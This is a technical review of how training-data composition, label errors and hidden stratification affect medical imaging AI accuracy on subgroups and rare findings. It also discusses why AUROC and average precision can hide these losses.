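Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, provided early evidence that the sex ratio of training data affects a classifier's performance. They trained a network to recognise 14 conditions on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using training sets of 48,568 images and varying the share of women from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. The male and female sets had the same number of cases of each condition, so case numbers could not explain the results. Over 20 random splits, AUROC fell when the researchers trained on one sex and tested on the other. Even when the less common sex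 made up 25% of the training images, its average AUROC was significantly lower than with a balanced set. The researchers found the same pattern with two other network designs and with the CheXpert collection.

The same experiment also shows that adding more images of a group can stop improving results for that group. Larrazabal and colleagues found no significant difference in performance for women between a balanced training set and an all-female set of the same size, although the balanced set had half as many women. They concluded that dataset designers should prioritise diversity.

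Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment with one X-ray per patient, because some patients in the NIH collection had as many as 184. They also found that the mix of men and women in the training data affects performance, strongly for some conditions, but that it does not explain the performance gap between the sexes. For pneumothorax in the NIH collection, the models did better on men even when trained only on women. In CheXpert, they did better on women whatever the training mix.

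Weng and colleagues then tested whether breast tissue was hiding the lungs. They cropped off the lower two-fifths of every X-ray, and the gap remained. They also tested the pneumothorax model trained on each collection on the other collection, and large gaps appeared only on NIH test images, regardless of which collection the model was trained on. This suggests that the gap comes from the NIH images or labels, such as recording quality or label errors, rather than from a shortage of women in training.

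Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, found a case in which training on the other sex worked better than training on the patients' own. They tested segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ, and measured accuracy with the Dice score (twice the area shared by two outlines, divided by the sum of their areas). They used abdominal CT scans from two public collections, TotalSegmentator and AMOS, and trained models on one sex at a time, with training sets of equal size. Models trained on women scored about 6% lower on men's kidneys in TotalSegmentator than models trained on men. But for the left kidneys of women in AMOS, models trained only on men scored 1.25% higher than models trained only on women.

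Čevora and colleagues suggest that variety in the images matters more than the patients' recorded sex. In TotalSegmentator, kidney volume varied more among men than women (standard deviation 80 mL versus 69 mL), so a model trained on men had a wider range of kidneys to learn from. This explanation is plausible but rests on a loose correlation, and the 1.25% advantage is small. Because almost everyone has kidneys, the experiment also provides little evidence about findings with few examples.

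A controlled experiment on skin images also found that the sex and age of patients in the training set affected accuracy differently. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) compared training sets with seven sex ratios and three age profiles. Models did better on men when men made up most of the training set, while the basic model did about equally well on both sexes when the set was balanced or leaned moderately towards women. Models did best on the youngest patients whatever the age profile. The researchers did no significance tests, and their age comparison mixes the effects of age and training set size, since the mostly older set had 2,348 images and the mostly younger set had 4,740.

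Belonging to the largest group does not guarantee good results either. In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) report that several models that write radiology reports do worse on MIMIC-CXR for White patients, the largest group in that dataset.

### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues offer an explanation for these conflicting results. They took models trained on a random sample of a dataset and fine-tuned them, which means training them on further data. For each attribute, they made 11 fine-tuning sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and fine-tuned nine models on each set. They did this for chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR (detecting pleural effusion), skin images from HAM10000 (detecting malignant lesions), online comments (detecting abuse) and coloured pictures of digits.

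They then fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on positives and on negatives. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that balanced accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as the group's share of the fine-tuning set goes from 0% to 100%. In MIMIC-CXR, the model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning set included any. In HAM10000, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the fine-tuning set had none from that source.

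The size of the effect depends heavily on how much of the model the researchers retrained. The table shows slopes for balanced accuracy, averaged over nine runs.

| Collection | Groups | Final layer retrained | Whole model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Women, men | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Under 60, over 60 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Side view, frontal view | 0.001 | 0.034 |
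| MIMIC-CXR | Portable machine, fixed machine | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| HAM10000 | Men, women | 0.004 | 0.058 |
| HAM10000 | Under 50, over 50 | −0.011 | 0.049 |
| HAM10000 | Lesion on trunk, lesion on limbs | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| HAM10000 | Source of the images | 0.020 | 0.129 |
| HAM10000 | Random split | −0.001 | −0.010 |

The mix of sexes and ages barely matters in MIMIC-CXR, but it matters considerably in HAM10000 once the whole model is retrained. The skin experiment used 3,184 fine-tuning images and the X-ray experiment used 22,353. Alloula and colleagues also found slightly larger effects in MIMIC-CXR when they shrank the fine-tuning set. Developers of small datasets may therefore have more reason to worry about this mix, although the two experiments also used different kinds of network.

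Alloula and colleagues first tested three common explanations for why some groups are more sensitive than others. Groups did not consistently gain more from extra images if they were scarce in the original training data, if the model initially performed badly on them, or if the condition was unusually common or rare among them. Some of these factors correlated with sensitivity in individual datasets, but none did in all of them.

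Their own explanation, the latent separation hypothesis, is about how the network represents images. Before its final layer, a network converts each image into a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in the X-ray model. This list is the image's position in latent space, and the final layer draws a boundary through that space between positive and negative images. If images of men and women with an effusion fall in the same region, a boundary learned from men also works for women. Otherwise, the model needs examples from both groups.

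In the digit experiment, a network that had learned to tell even digits from odd ones coped with a colour missing from the fine-tuning set, because colour has nothing to do with whether a digit is even. It did badly when digits below five were missing, because learning the shape of a 7 does not help it recognise a 2.

Alloula and colleagues measured separation with total variation distance, the largest difference between two groups in the probability that an image falls in any given region of the space. It is 0 if the groups overlap completely and 1 if they do not overlap at all. They compared groups only among images with the same label, so that a difference in prevalence would not count as separation.

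They also proved a bound for two models that share the same fixed latent space and differ only in their final layers, which were learned from datasets that differ only in the mix of groups. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for both positive and negative images, switching from one model to the other changes a group's balanced accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall balanced accuracy. With ε at 0.05 and an overall change of 0.01, the group's balanced accuracy can change by at most 0.11.

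A group's accuracy is the probability that its images fall on the correct side of the boundary. Because the groups nearly overlap, this probability is within ε of the accuracy for all patients under each of the two models. The change in a group's accuracy from one model to the other is therefore within 2ε of the change in overall accuracy.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on sensitivity to the mix. It guarantees that closely overlapping groups will be insensitive, but not that well-separated groups will be sensitive. It also assumes a yes-or-no task and a fixed latent space, so it covers the table's final-layer column, where no slope exceeds 0.02. The large effects come from retraining the whole model, where the theorem does not strictly apply.

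The limit can also be too loose to be useful. In HAM10000, where the smallest group had 60 images, even randomly chosen groups had a measured distance above 0.25, which puts the limit above 0.5. Alloula and colleagues also measured the distance separately for each number in the list and averaged the results. This can make the measured distance smaller than the one in the theorem, because two groups can have similar values for each number and still differ in how the numbers combine.

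Separation and sensitivity also rose together when the researchers retrained the whole model or trained it from scratch, with correlation coefficients between 0.33 and 0.93. To test for cause and effect, they penalised separation during the first stage of training on MIMIC-CXR. Separation fell by about 13%, and the average slope for five attributes fell from 0.010 to 0. Overall accuracy also fell, from 0.794 to 0.737, so part of the change may come from a weaker model that had less to gain from any data.

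Image-related attributes usually separated the groups more than demographic ones did. When Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned two foundation models (large models pretrained on many images), balancing the data by X-ray view or type of machine raised average group accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but balancing by sex or race had little effect.

*A4-MR* (2026) reports that magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) classifiers trained only on scans from GE machines lost 10 to 18 AUROC points on scans from Siemens machines. A training set that mixed the two makes did as well as a Siemens-only set of the same size, so the loss came from the missing machine type rather than a lack of scans.

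The hypothesis suggests which cells need their own examples. Examples of solid nodules may help little in detecting ground-glass nodules, because the two look different. But a model may learn to detect solid nodules from examples in either women or men, because they look much the same in both. Alloula and colleagues did not test attributes of a rare finding, though. Their X-ray task was detecting pleural effusion, which was present in about 22% of the images, and their only racial groups were White and non-White.

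### The best mix depends on the number of positives

The same training mix can also help or hurt depending on the number of positive cases. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned foundation models on patients under 60, on patients aged 60 or over, or on both. One task was to detect enlarged hearts in PadChest, using 100 to 500 positive images and 5,000 negatives. The other was to detect diabetic eye disease in a set of 4,147 retinal photographs, using 100 to 400 positives and 1,000 negatives. For a given number of positives, every training set was the same size, and all the models were tested on the same patients of all ages.

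With 100 positive X-rays, a model pretrained on chest images had higher average precision after training on one age group than on a mixture, by 0.058 for younger patients and 0.105 for older ones. With 300 positives, the mixture beat the younger group alone by 0.030. With 500, neither age group alone was significantly better than the mixture.

The direction of the change also depended on the model. As the number of positive X-rays grew, the chest model went from doing better with older patients to doing better with younger ones, while a general-purpose model shifted towards doing better with older patients. On the retinal images, both models shifted towards older patients.

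These results are not a reliable basis for choosing a mix. The researchers estimated uncertainty by resampling the test patients, which does not capture how much performance varies between training runs. With 100 positives, that variation could be large, and it might explain why a mixture did worse than both of its parts. Adding positives while keeping the negatives fixed also raised the prevalence in training, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. The study does show that the best mix at 500 positives may not be the best at 100, and many of the rare findings in public collections have fewer than 100.

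### When wrong labels set the threshold

A model can rank scans well and still miss half the cases because its developers chose the threshold using faulty labels. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied this in models that distinguish dense from less dense breast tissue on mammograms. Hologic machines supplied 89% of the images, GE 8% and Fujifilm 3%. For one make at a time, they deliberately changed the label to "not dense" for 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories. They then set the threshold to give a 10% false positive rate on a validation set, a separate set of images for tuning the model.

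When the Hologic training images had wrong labels but the validation set had correct ones, the model detected 89.8% of dense cases on Hologic machines, close to the 91.5% it detected when all labels were correct. When the validation set had the same wrong labels, it detected 51.8%. The false positive rate for Hologic also fell, from 9.6% to 1.2%, as happens when a threshold is too high.

The size of the drop follows almost directly from the numbers of images. Changing the labels added about 23,000 dense images to the roughly 96,000 labelled "not dense", so about 19% of the images with that label were in fact dense. A good model gives those images high scores, and each one above the threshold counts as a false alarm. To keep false alarms at 10% of the images labelled "not dense", the threshold has to rise until the model flags only about half of the mislabelled ones. Correctly labelled dense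 images have similar scores, so the model misses about half of them too.

Wrong labels in a small group had a different effect. When Stanley and colleagues put wrong labels on Fujifilm images, the share of dense Fujifilm cases that the model detected fell from 92.3% to 75.0%, even with a correctly labeled validation set. Results for the other two makes hardly changed. The model could identify the make of machine perfectly, so it could learn a separate, faulty rule for Fujifilm images.

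*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) explains this with the law of total probability. The probability of disease given an image is the average of each group's probability of disease for that image, weighted by how likely the image is to belong to that group. If the image reveals the group, that group's probability dominates the average, and the model can learn a separate rule for each group. Otherwise, the groups share a rule, and errors in one group's labels spread to the others. Across eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, models identified the group with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.99.

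The Hologic kind of error would affect rare findings differently. If a finding is present in 0.1% of scans and radiologists leave it out of 30% of the reports in which it belongs, the omitted cases make up only about 0.03% of the negatives. A threshold based on a 10% false positive rate would hardly move. A threshold based on precision would be more vulnerable, because the model's correct flags on the omitted cases would count as false alarms, and there are few correctly labeled cases to outweigh them.

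## How much accuracy is lost on rare findings, locations and appearances?

Measuring how badly a model does on one kind of case requires labelling that kind of case in the test images. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, did this for three X-ray collections. They used the term hidden stratification for poor performance on an unlabelled subset of a class that is masked by good performance on the class as a whole. A "lung cancer" label, for example, covers both solid and hazy tumours. The medical results first appeared in a 2019 preprint by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, and the 2020 version added an experiment on everyday photographs.

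### Fractures, implants and chest drains

One of the collections came from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, where a network detected hip fractures on pelvic X-rays with an AUROC of 0.994. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, sorted the fractures by location and appearance, and the team measured the network's sensitivity for each type at the same threshold.

| Fracture | Cases | Sensitivity |
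|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 0.981 |
| Pertrochanteric (through the bony prominences at the top of the thigh bone) | 319 | 0.997 |
| Subcapital (just below the ball of the joint) | 169 | 0.987 |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 0.911 |
| Subtrochanteric (below the prominences) | 29 | 0.957 |
| Subtle | 38 | 0.900 |
| Mildly displaced | 185 | 0.983 |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 0.996 |

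The network missed 8.9% of cervical fractures and 10% of subtle ones, compared with 1.9% of all fractures. Both differences are statistically significant. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the cases but more than half of the misses (about 7 out of 12).

Rarity alone does not explain these losses. The network detected 95.7% of subtrochanteric fractures, the rarest by location, but a smaller share of cervical fractures, which were nearly three times as common. There were only 29 subtrochanteric cases, though, so one more miss would have lowered their detection rate by more than three points.

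The AUROCs for cervical and subtle fractures did not differ significantly from the overall AUROC. With a threshold low enough to flag half of the fracture-free X-rays, the network detected all the cervical fractures and 95% of the subtle ones. That is too many false alarms for clinical use, but the result suggests that the threshold caused much of the accuracy loss on cervical fractures.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues isolated the effect of having fewer examples in an experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. They trained a network on the broad labels only. When they removed three-quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training set, accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on dolphins but only from 0.69 to 0.65 on the broad class of marine mammals. Removing three-quarters of the mountain pictures lowered accuracy by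 19 points on mountains and 5 on their broad class. Giving a quarter of the dolphin or mountain pictures a random wrong label lowered accuracy by 5 points for dolphins and 17 for mountains.

A network trained on 13,942 cases from MURA, a public collection of limb X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal", did worst on the most common abnormality. On 714 test cases, its AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.76 for degenerative joint disease (43% of cases) and 0.98 for implanted metal (11% of cases).

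The labels account for part of the difference. A radiologist's review of the collection found that only 60% of the cases with degenerative disease had originally been labeled abnormal, compared with 85% of those with metal and 92% of those with fractures. Appearance also matters, since metal is much brighter than anything else on an X-ray, while worn joints look only slightly different from healthy ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that the lower accuracy on degenerative disease harms patients, because the condition is rarely urgent or unexpected.

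The loss on pneumothorax is more dangerous. The team took an existing model trained on the NIH collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and a radiologist looked through its errors. Many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain, so the radiologist recorded whether each pneumothorax in the test set had one. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. A drain means doctors have already found and treated the pneumothorax, so the model did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

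This problem is hard to see in the overall AUROC of 0.87. According to the paper, 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain. If the team compared both groups with the same healthy X-rays, the overall AUROC should be 0.91, the average of 0.94 and 0.77 weighted by group size. An AUROC of 0.87 would fit a test set in which about 60% had a drain, so the mix of cases is uncertain. A shortcut may also not explain the whole gap between the groups, because untreated pneumothoraces are often small and radiologists miss them too.

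Labelling every attribute by hand is slow, so the team also tried to find the weak groups automatically. They clustered the positive test images by the network's internal representations and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so someone looking through both would probably notice the pattern. For MURA, the clusters hardly differed in their shares of metal or degenerative disease, so the method would have missed the problem.

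### A commercial system that did not lose accuracy without drains

A model may rely less on chest drains if its training labels mark them separately. Seah, Tang and colleagues tested this in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (BMJ Open, 2021), using Annalise CXR, a commercial program trained to report 124 findings on chest X-rays. Three chest radiologists labelled 2,557 examinations from Australian clinics and the American MIMIC-CXR collection. The AUROC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981 overall (166 cases) and 0.986 without a drain (65 cases). For tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe aside, it was 0.997 overall and 0.998 without a drain.

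The largest drop, to 0.968, was for simple pneumothorax in patients who were lying down or only partly upright. The training labels covered three of the four tested attributes but not position, which Seah and colleagues take as circumstantial evidence that detailed labels help. But air in the chest is also harder to see when a patient lies flat, and the study did not train a version of the model without the drain label for comparison.

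Another way to prevent the shortcut is to leave out the images with drains. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* (2023) did so, marked the location of each pneumothorax, and reported AUROCs above 0.94 for patients lying down.

The developer, Annalise.ai, funded the Annalise CXR study, and nine of the eleven authors, not including Oakden-Rayner, worked for the company or were on secondment to it. One of the three radiologists who labelled the test images also worked with the company. The test images came from the same population as the training images, so the program might do worse on other populations.

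The study also set a loose standard for "no meaningful loss", allowing the AUROC to fall by up to 0.05. At an AUROC of 0.981, the program rates a healthy X-ray as more suspicious than one with a pneumothorax in 1.9% of pairs, and a fall of 0.05 would raise that to 6.9%. The study compared only AUROCs. In the hip fracture data, the AUROCs did not differ significantly either, but the sensitivities did.

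The results for Annalise CXR suggest that pneumothorax models do not inevitably fail on untreated patients. It reached an AUROC of 0.986 on 65 cases without a drain, compared with 0.77 for the NIH model. But the two studies used different test images, so the difference does not show how much better Annalise CXR is.

### Thirty findings by frequency

The CXR-LT contest measures accuracy on many findings at once. In the 2026 edition, teams trained on PadChest images with labels derived from reports. Dong and colleagues tested the final predictions of 21 teams on 1,400 radiologist-checked images from PadChest-GR. The winner's mean average precision (mAP) over all 30 findings was 0.585 (95% confidence interval 0.540 to 0.621), and the runner-up's was 0.483.

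The table shows the average precision of the top four entries, averaged over the findings in each frequency band.

| Entry | Common (over 10% of images) | Medium (1–10%) | Rare (0.1–1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.734 | 0.484 | 0.468 |
| Second | 0.736 | 0.489 | 0.455 |
| Third | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.435 |
| Fourth | 0.690 | 0.429 | 0.359 |

Most of the drop occurs between the common and medium bands. The winner loses only 0.016 more from medium to rare, and the third entry does slightly better on rare findings than on medium ones. Scores for the common band average just three findings (enlarged heart, pleural effusion and an elongated aorta). Scores for the very rare band, 0.826 for the winner and 0.328 for the runner-up, are too unstable to interpret.

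Average precision falls with rarity even if a model separates sick from healthy patients equally well for every finding. Suppose a model catches 80% of cases and flags 5% of images without the finding. If 15% of images have the finding, 74% of its flags are correct. If 0.5% have it, only 7% are. So the table shows how much less useful flags become for rarer findings, but it doesn't measure how much less the model has learned about them.

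Findings also differ in how easy they are to see. The winner's average precision was 0.965 for support devices, 0.931 for central venous catheters and 0.899 for signs of past open-chest surgery, which usually leaves metal wires in the breastbone. Metal is easy to detect, as with the implants in MURA. The winner scored 0.479 for nodules and 0.129 for masses, and none of the six ranked teams scored higher on masses. This is one of the most worrying results in the contest because masses are larger than nodules and more likely to be cancer.

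Earlier editions are hard to compare directly. In the 2024 edition, which used MIMIC-CXR images and 40 findings, Lin and colleagues report that the winner scored an mAP of 0.567 on findings in more than 10% of images, 0.263 on those in 1–10%, and 0.136 on those in fewer than 1%. The top four entries were within 0.011 of each other on the rarest group, even though the winner had added synthetic images and others had given rare findings more weight in training.

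The best overall mAP fell from 0.372 in 2023 to 0.281 in 2024, mostly because the organisers added 19 rare findings. On the 26 findings from 2023, the top four entries of 2024 scored between 0.370 and 0.373, almost the same as the previous year's best.

The much higher scores of 2026 do not show that models improved, because they come from a different hospital, a different list of findings and better test labels. Some of the apparent loss on rare findings may come from errors in the test labels. The 2024 winner scored 0.371 on the 26 older findings when software produced the test labels, and 0.519 on 406 examinations that people labelled by hand from the reports. The two test sets also contain different mixes of cases, so the difference does not measure label error alone.

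### Lung nodules by texture, size and location

AI models may miss the hazy lung nodules that matter most for follow-up, though the evidence is clearer for X-rays than for CT. *A Systematic Review* (2025) reports that detection programs for chest X-rays had significantly higher sensitivity for solid nodules than for part-solid or pure ground-glass ones. In one study it describes, the AUROC was 0.71 for calcified nodules but 0.55, barely better than guessing, for the non-calcified nodules that mattered clinically.

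Small nodules are also hard to detect. In another study in the review, AI found 45% of those under 1 cm, while human readers found 25%.

Radiologists also find hazy (ground-glass) nodules harder to detect. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (2026) examined nodule detection in routine practice. After adjustment for other characteristics, one reader's odds of finding a ground-glass nodule were about a fifth of the odds for a solid one. If this reader found 90% of solid nodules, they would find about 65% of comparable ground-glass ones. The reader's odds were also lower for nodules near the centre of the lung (0.40 times) or next to a blood vessel (0.30 times), and nearly six times higher for nodules over 8 mm. A second reader, who had the highest sensitivity, showed no significant loss on any attribute. Location significantly affected one of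 the AI systems.

*Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment* (2026) also suggests that location affects detection. Two of the tools found 93.8% and 96.2% of the most suspicious nodules in patients with incidental findings. The six missed nodules were all at the edge of the lung, four on the diaphragm and two beside the mediastinum, the central part of the chest that contains the heart. The study included no ground-glass nodules, so its high sensitivities do not apply to them.

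The same study suggests that the tools are much worse at describing nodules than at finding them. They agreed almost perfectly with the radiology reports on where the nodules were, with a kappa of 0.95 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). For nodule type, kappa was only about 0.45. Some of that disagreement may come from the reports, since radiologists also disagree about texture, but getting the type wrong can still lead to the wrong follow-up.

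### Breast lesions by appearance and density

In mammography, the best-documented loss of accuracy is on architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape without a clear mass. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 29,144 small crops of mammograms from Emory University's hospitals. Positive crops showed areas a radiologist had marked as needing further tests, and negative crops showed normal tissue from similar patients. On 13,390 test crops, the network had an AUROC of 0.975 and a sensitivity of 0.927.

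| Appearance | Test crops | Share that were cancer | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1,776 | 0.5% | 0.949 | 0.980 |
| Asymmetry | 2,510 | 3.9% | 0.937 | 0.977 |
| Calcification | 5,372 | 1.5% | 0.939 | 0.974 |
| Architectural distortion | 579 | 3.3% | 0.810 | 0.914 |

The network missed 19% of the distortions, compared with 5–6% of the other three types. Distortion was the rarest type and one of the two most likely to be cancer. Woo and colleagues measured agreement with the radiologists who marked the areas, not cancer detection. Doctors never biopsied 93% of the test crops, and 175 were cancer. In a regression that adjusted for patient and image characteristics, the risk ratio for missed distortions was only 1.04, far smaller than the raw gap suggests.

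Studies of confirmed cancers give a less clear picture because they include so few missed cancers. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025), the AI failed to locate 13 malignant lesions, 4% of the total. Six were spiculated or poorly defined masses, and only one was a distortion. Human readers had a median error rate of 63% on the same lesions. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) looked at 26 cancers that either the AI or the human readers had missed. The median size was 9 mm for cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those the readers missed.

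AI might also be expected to miss lobular cancer, which often spreads through the breast without forming a distinct lump. *Unique Molecular Alteration of Lobular Breast Cancer* (2025), a review, cites one study in which a detection program found 80% of 153 lobular cancers and another with a sensitivity of 96.6%. In the first study, the program also placed an average of 3.9 false marks on each mammogram. Without each program's results on other cancers, we can't tell from these detection rates whether AI is less accurate on lobular cancer.

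A prospective screening study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), points the other way. Six of the ten cancers that only the AI detected were lobular or had a lobular component, compared with two of the thirteen that it missed. The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, but they fit the idea that AI can find some lobular cancers that readers overlook. All ten cancers that only the AI detected had an AI score of 10, and eight of the thirteen it missed had a score of 9. A lower threshold might therefore have caught many of the missed cancers, but with more false alarms.

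In the Emory data, the main problem in dense breasts was false alarms. Compared with the reference group, the risk of a false positive was 1.9 times as high in the second-densest category and 2.5 times as high in the densest. Sensitivity was 0.899 in the densest category and 0.942 in the second-least dense. *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography* (2026) found no loss in dense breasts, where AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.96 in the others. But it included only 15 cancers, and AUROC can stay high even when one group has more false alarms at a fixed threshold.

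### General-purpose models and rare diseases

The models discussed so far were trained to detect particular findings. Multimodal large language models are general-purpose systems that accept images as well as text, and some tests suggest they do better on rare diseases than on common ones. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds in ordinary hospital cases.

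The RadM-Bench benchmark has 720 cases. Half are English-language teaching cases from Eurorad, a public website, and 46% of them involve rare diseases. The other half are routine cases from a Chinese hospital, and 31 of them (9%) involve rare diseases. Ten models each listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two radiologists gave each diagnosis up to 3 points for completeness, and diagnoses lower on the list counted for less. A complete diagnosis scored 3 in first place and 1.8 in third. Every model averaged below 1.5 on both sets.

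The table shows the average scores of two of the models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Cases and input | o3, common | o3, rare | Gemini, common | Gemini, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching cases, patient history only | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Teaching cases, history and images | 1.04 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| Routine cases, history only | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Routine cases, history and images | 0.76 | 1.15 | 0.76 | 1.20 |

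On the teaching cases, nine of the ten models did better on rare diseases than on common ones when they had only the history, and all ten did once they had images. On the routine cases, seven of the ten did better on common diseases when they had only the history. With images, five did better on rare diseases and five on common ones.

The models may have scored higher on the teaching cases because those cases were in their training data, since Eurorad is on the open web. Wu and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it. Teaching cases are also chosen because they are instructive, and their histories may contain stronger clues than ordinary ones. Language probably doesn't explain the lower scores on routine cases, because all ten models scored even lower when the researchers translated the Chinese histories into English.

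Five models showed the advantage again on routine cases, which memorising Eurorad cannot explain because the hospital never published those cases. But this result comes from 31 patients across up to nine specialties, and the researchers used different lists of rare diseases for the two halves of the benchmark. Some rare diseases may also look distinctive, which makes them easier to name once someone has picked out the right image.

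A radiologist chose the images that the models received. When the researchers replaced these images with the full scan series, sampled at the higher of two rates, all eight models that could handle the input scored 5–31% lower. The scores on the chosen images therefore measure how well a model names a disease once a radiologist has found the abnormality, which is easier than finding a rare abnormality in a complete scan. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

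## Why do headline scores hide these losses, and how many cases does a fair test need?

A model's overall sensitivity is an average over every kind of case in the test set, weighted by the number of cases of each kind. A rare kind carries little weight, so a model can miss most of those cases and still score well overall.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 scans with a nodule, 950 of them solid and 50 ground-glass, and a developer updates the model.

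| | Solid nodules found | Ground-glass nodules found | All nodules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 855 of 950 (90%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 875 of 1,000 (87.5%) |
| After the update | 874 of 950 (92%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 879 of 1,000 (87.9%) |

A developer who looks only at the last column will release the update, although it misses 45 ground-glass nodules and the old version missed 30. If a share w of the cases has sensitivity b and the rest have sensitivity a, the overall sensitivity is a − w(a − b). A subset that makes up 5% of the cases and has a sensitivity 50 points below the rest therefore lowers the overall sensitivity by only 2.5 points.

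AUROC hides poor performance on a subset in the same way when all the subsets share the same negatives. mAP gives every finding equal weight, so a rare finding affects the score as much as a common one. But mAP can still hide poor performance on a rare appearance of a finding, because solid and ground-glass nodules are scored together in a single AP.

### High AUROC, mostly false alarms

AUROC does not depend on prevalence, but precision does. If S is the sensitivity, F the false positive rate and π the prevalence,

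precision = Sπ / [Sπ + F(1 − π)]

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to testing methods, gives the example of a model with 68% sensitivity and a 4% false positive rate at prevalences of 50% and 5%. The last two rows of the table apply the same rates to rarer findings.

| Prevalence | Correct flags per 100,000 scans | False alarms per 100,000 scans | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
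| 50% | 34,000 | 2,000 | 94.4% |
| 5% | 3,400 | 3,800 | 47.2% |
| 1% | 680 | 3,960 | 14.7% |
| 0.1% | 68 | 3,996 | 1.7% |

AUROC is the same in every row because adding healthy scans changes neither the sensitivity nor the false positive rate. But at 0.1% prevalence, a radiologist would check about 60 flagged scans to find one true case. Average precision (AP) changes with precision, and in the guide's example it falls from 0.918 at 50% prevalence to 0.463 at 5%.

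Average precision (AP) is hard to compare between findings because a random ranking scores higher on common findings than on rare ones. The second task of the 2026 CXR-LT contest covered six findings that had no training labels. Scoliosis (a curved spine) was present in 273 of the 384 test images and goitre (an enlarged thyroid) in 36. The winner's AP was 0.878 for scoliosis and 0.617 for goitre, but a random ranking would score about 0.71 and 0.09. The model was therefore much further above chance on goitre, despite its lower AP.

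*meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing patient groups, includes precision gain, a measure that adjusts precision for prevalence (π). It is calculated as (precision − π) / [(1 − π) × precision], which is 0 at chance level and 1 when every flag is correct. A precision of 0.88 at the scoliosis prevalence becomes a precision gain of 0.66, and a precision of 0.62 at the goitre prevalence becomes 0.94.

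### Which score suits rare findings?

Many researchers believe that precision-based scores are better than AUROC when positives are rare. A much-cited source for this view is *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015). *ESR Essentials*, radiology guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, still calls the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, essentially the same as AP) "far more informative" than AUROC at low prevalence. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing measures for image analysis, warns that AUROC ignores precision when classes are uneven. Dong and colleagues ranked the contest entries by mAP for similar reasons.

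Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) disagree in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They simulated three classifiers on 10,000 cases with 1%, 10% and 50% positives, 1,000 times each. When the share of positives changed, AUROC stayed the same but AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting prevalence from AUPRC, dividing AUPRC by prevalence or rescaling the score did not remove the effect, because the size of the effect depends on the classifier. They suggest calculating AUROC only over false positive rates up to 10% when the highest-scoring cases matter most.

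McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show how the two scores value improvements differently. Set the threshold at the score of each true case in turn, and record the false positive rate F and the share of all images flagged, R. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of F

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F/R

Dividing by R gives the most weight to false alarms near the top of the list, where the model has flagged few images. Suppose only one image in a set of 1,000 has the finding. Moving it from second place to first raises AUROC by 0.001 and AP by 0.5, while moving it from 101st to 100th raises AUROC by the same 0.001 but AP by only 0.0001. AP therefore hardly changes when the model slightly improves its ranking of a patient whose disease it has nearly overlooked, although that patient matters most in screening.

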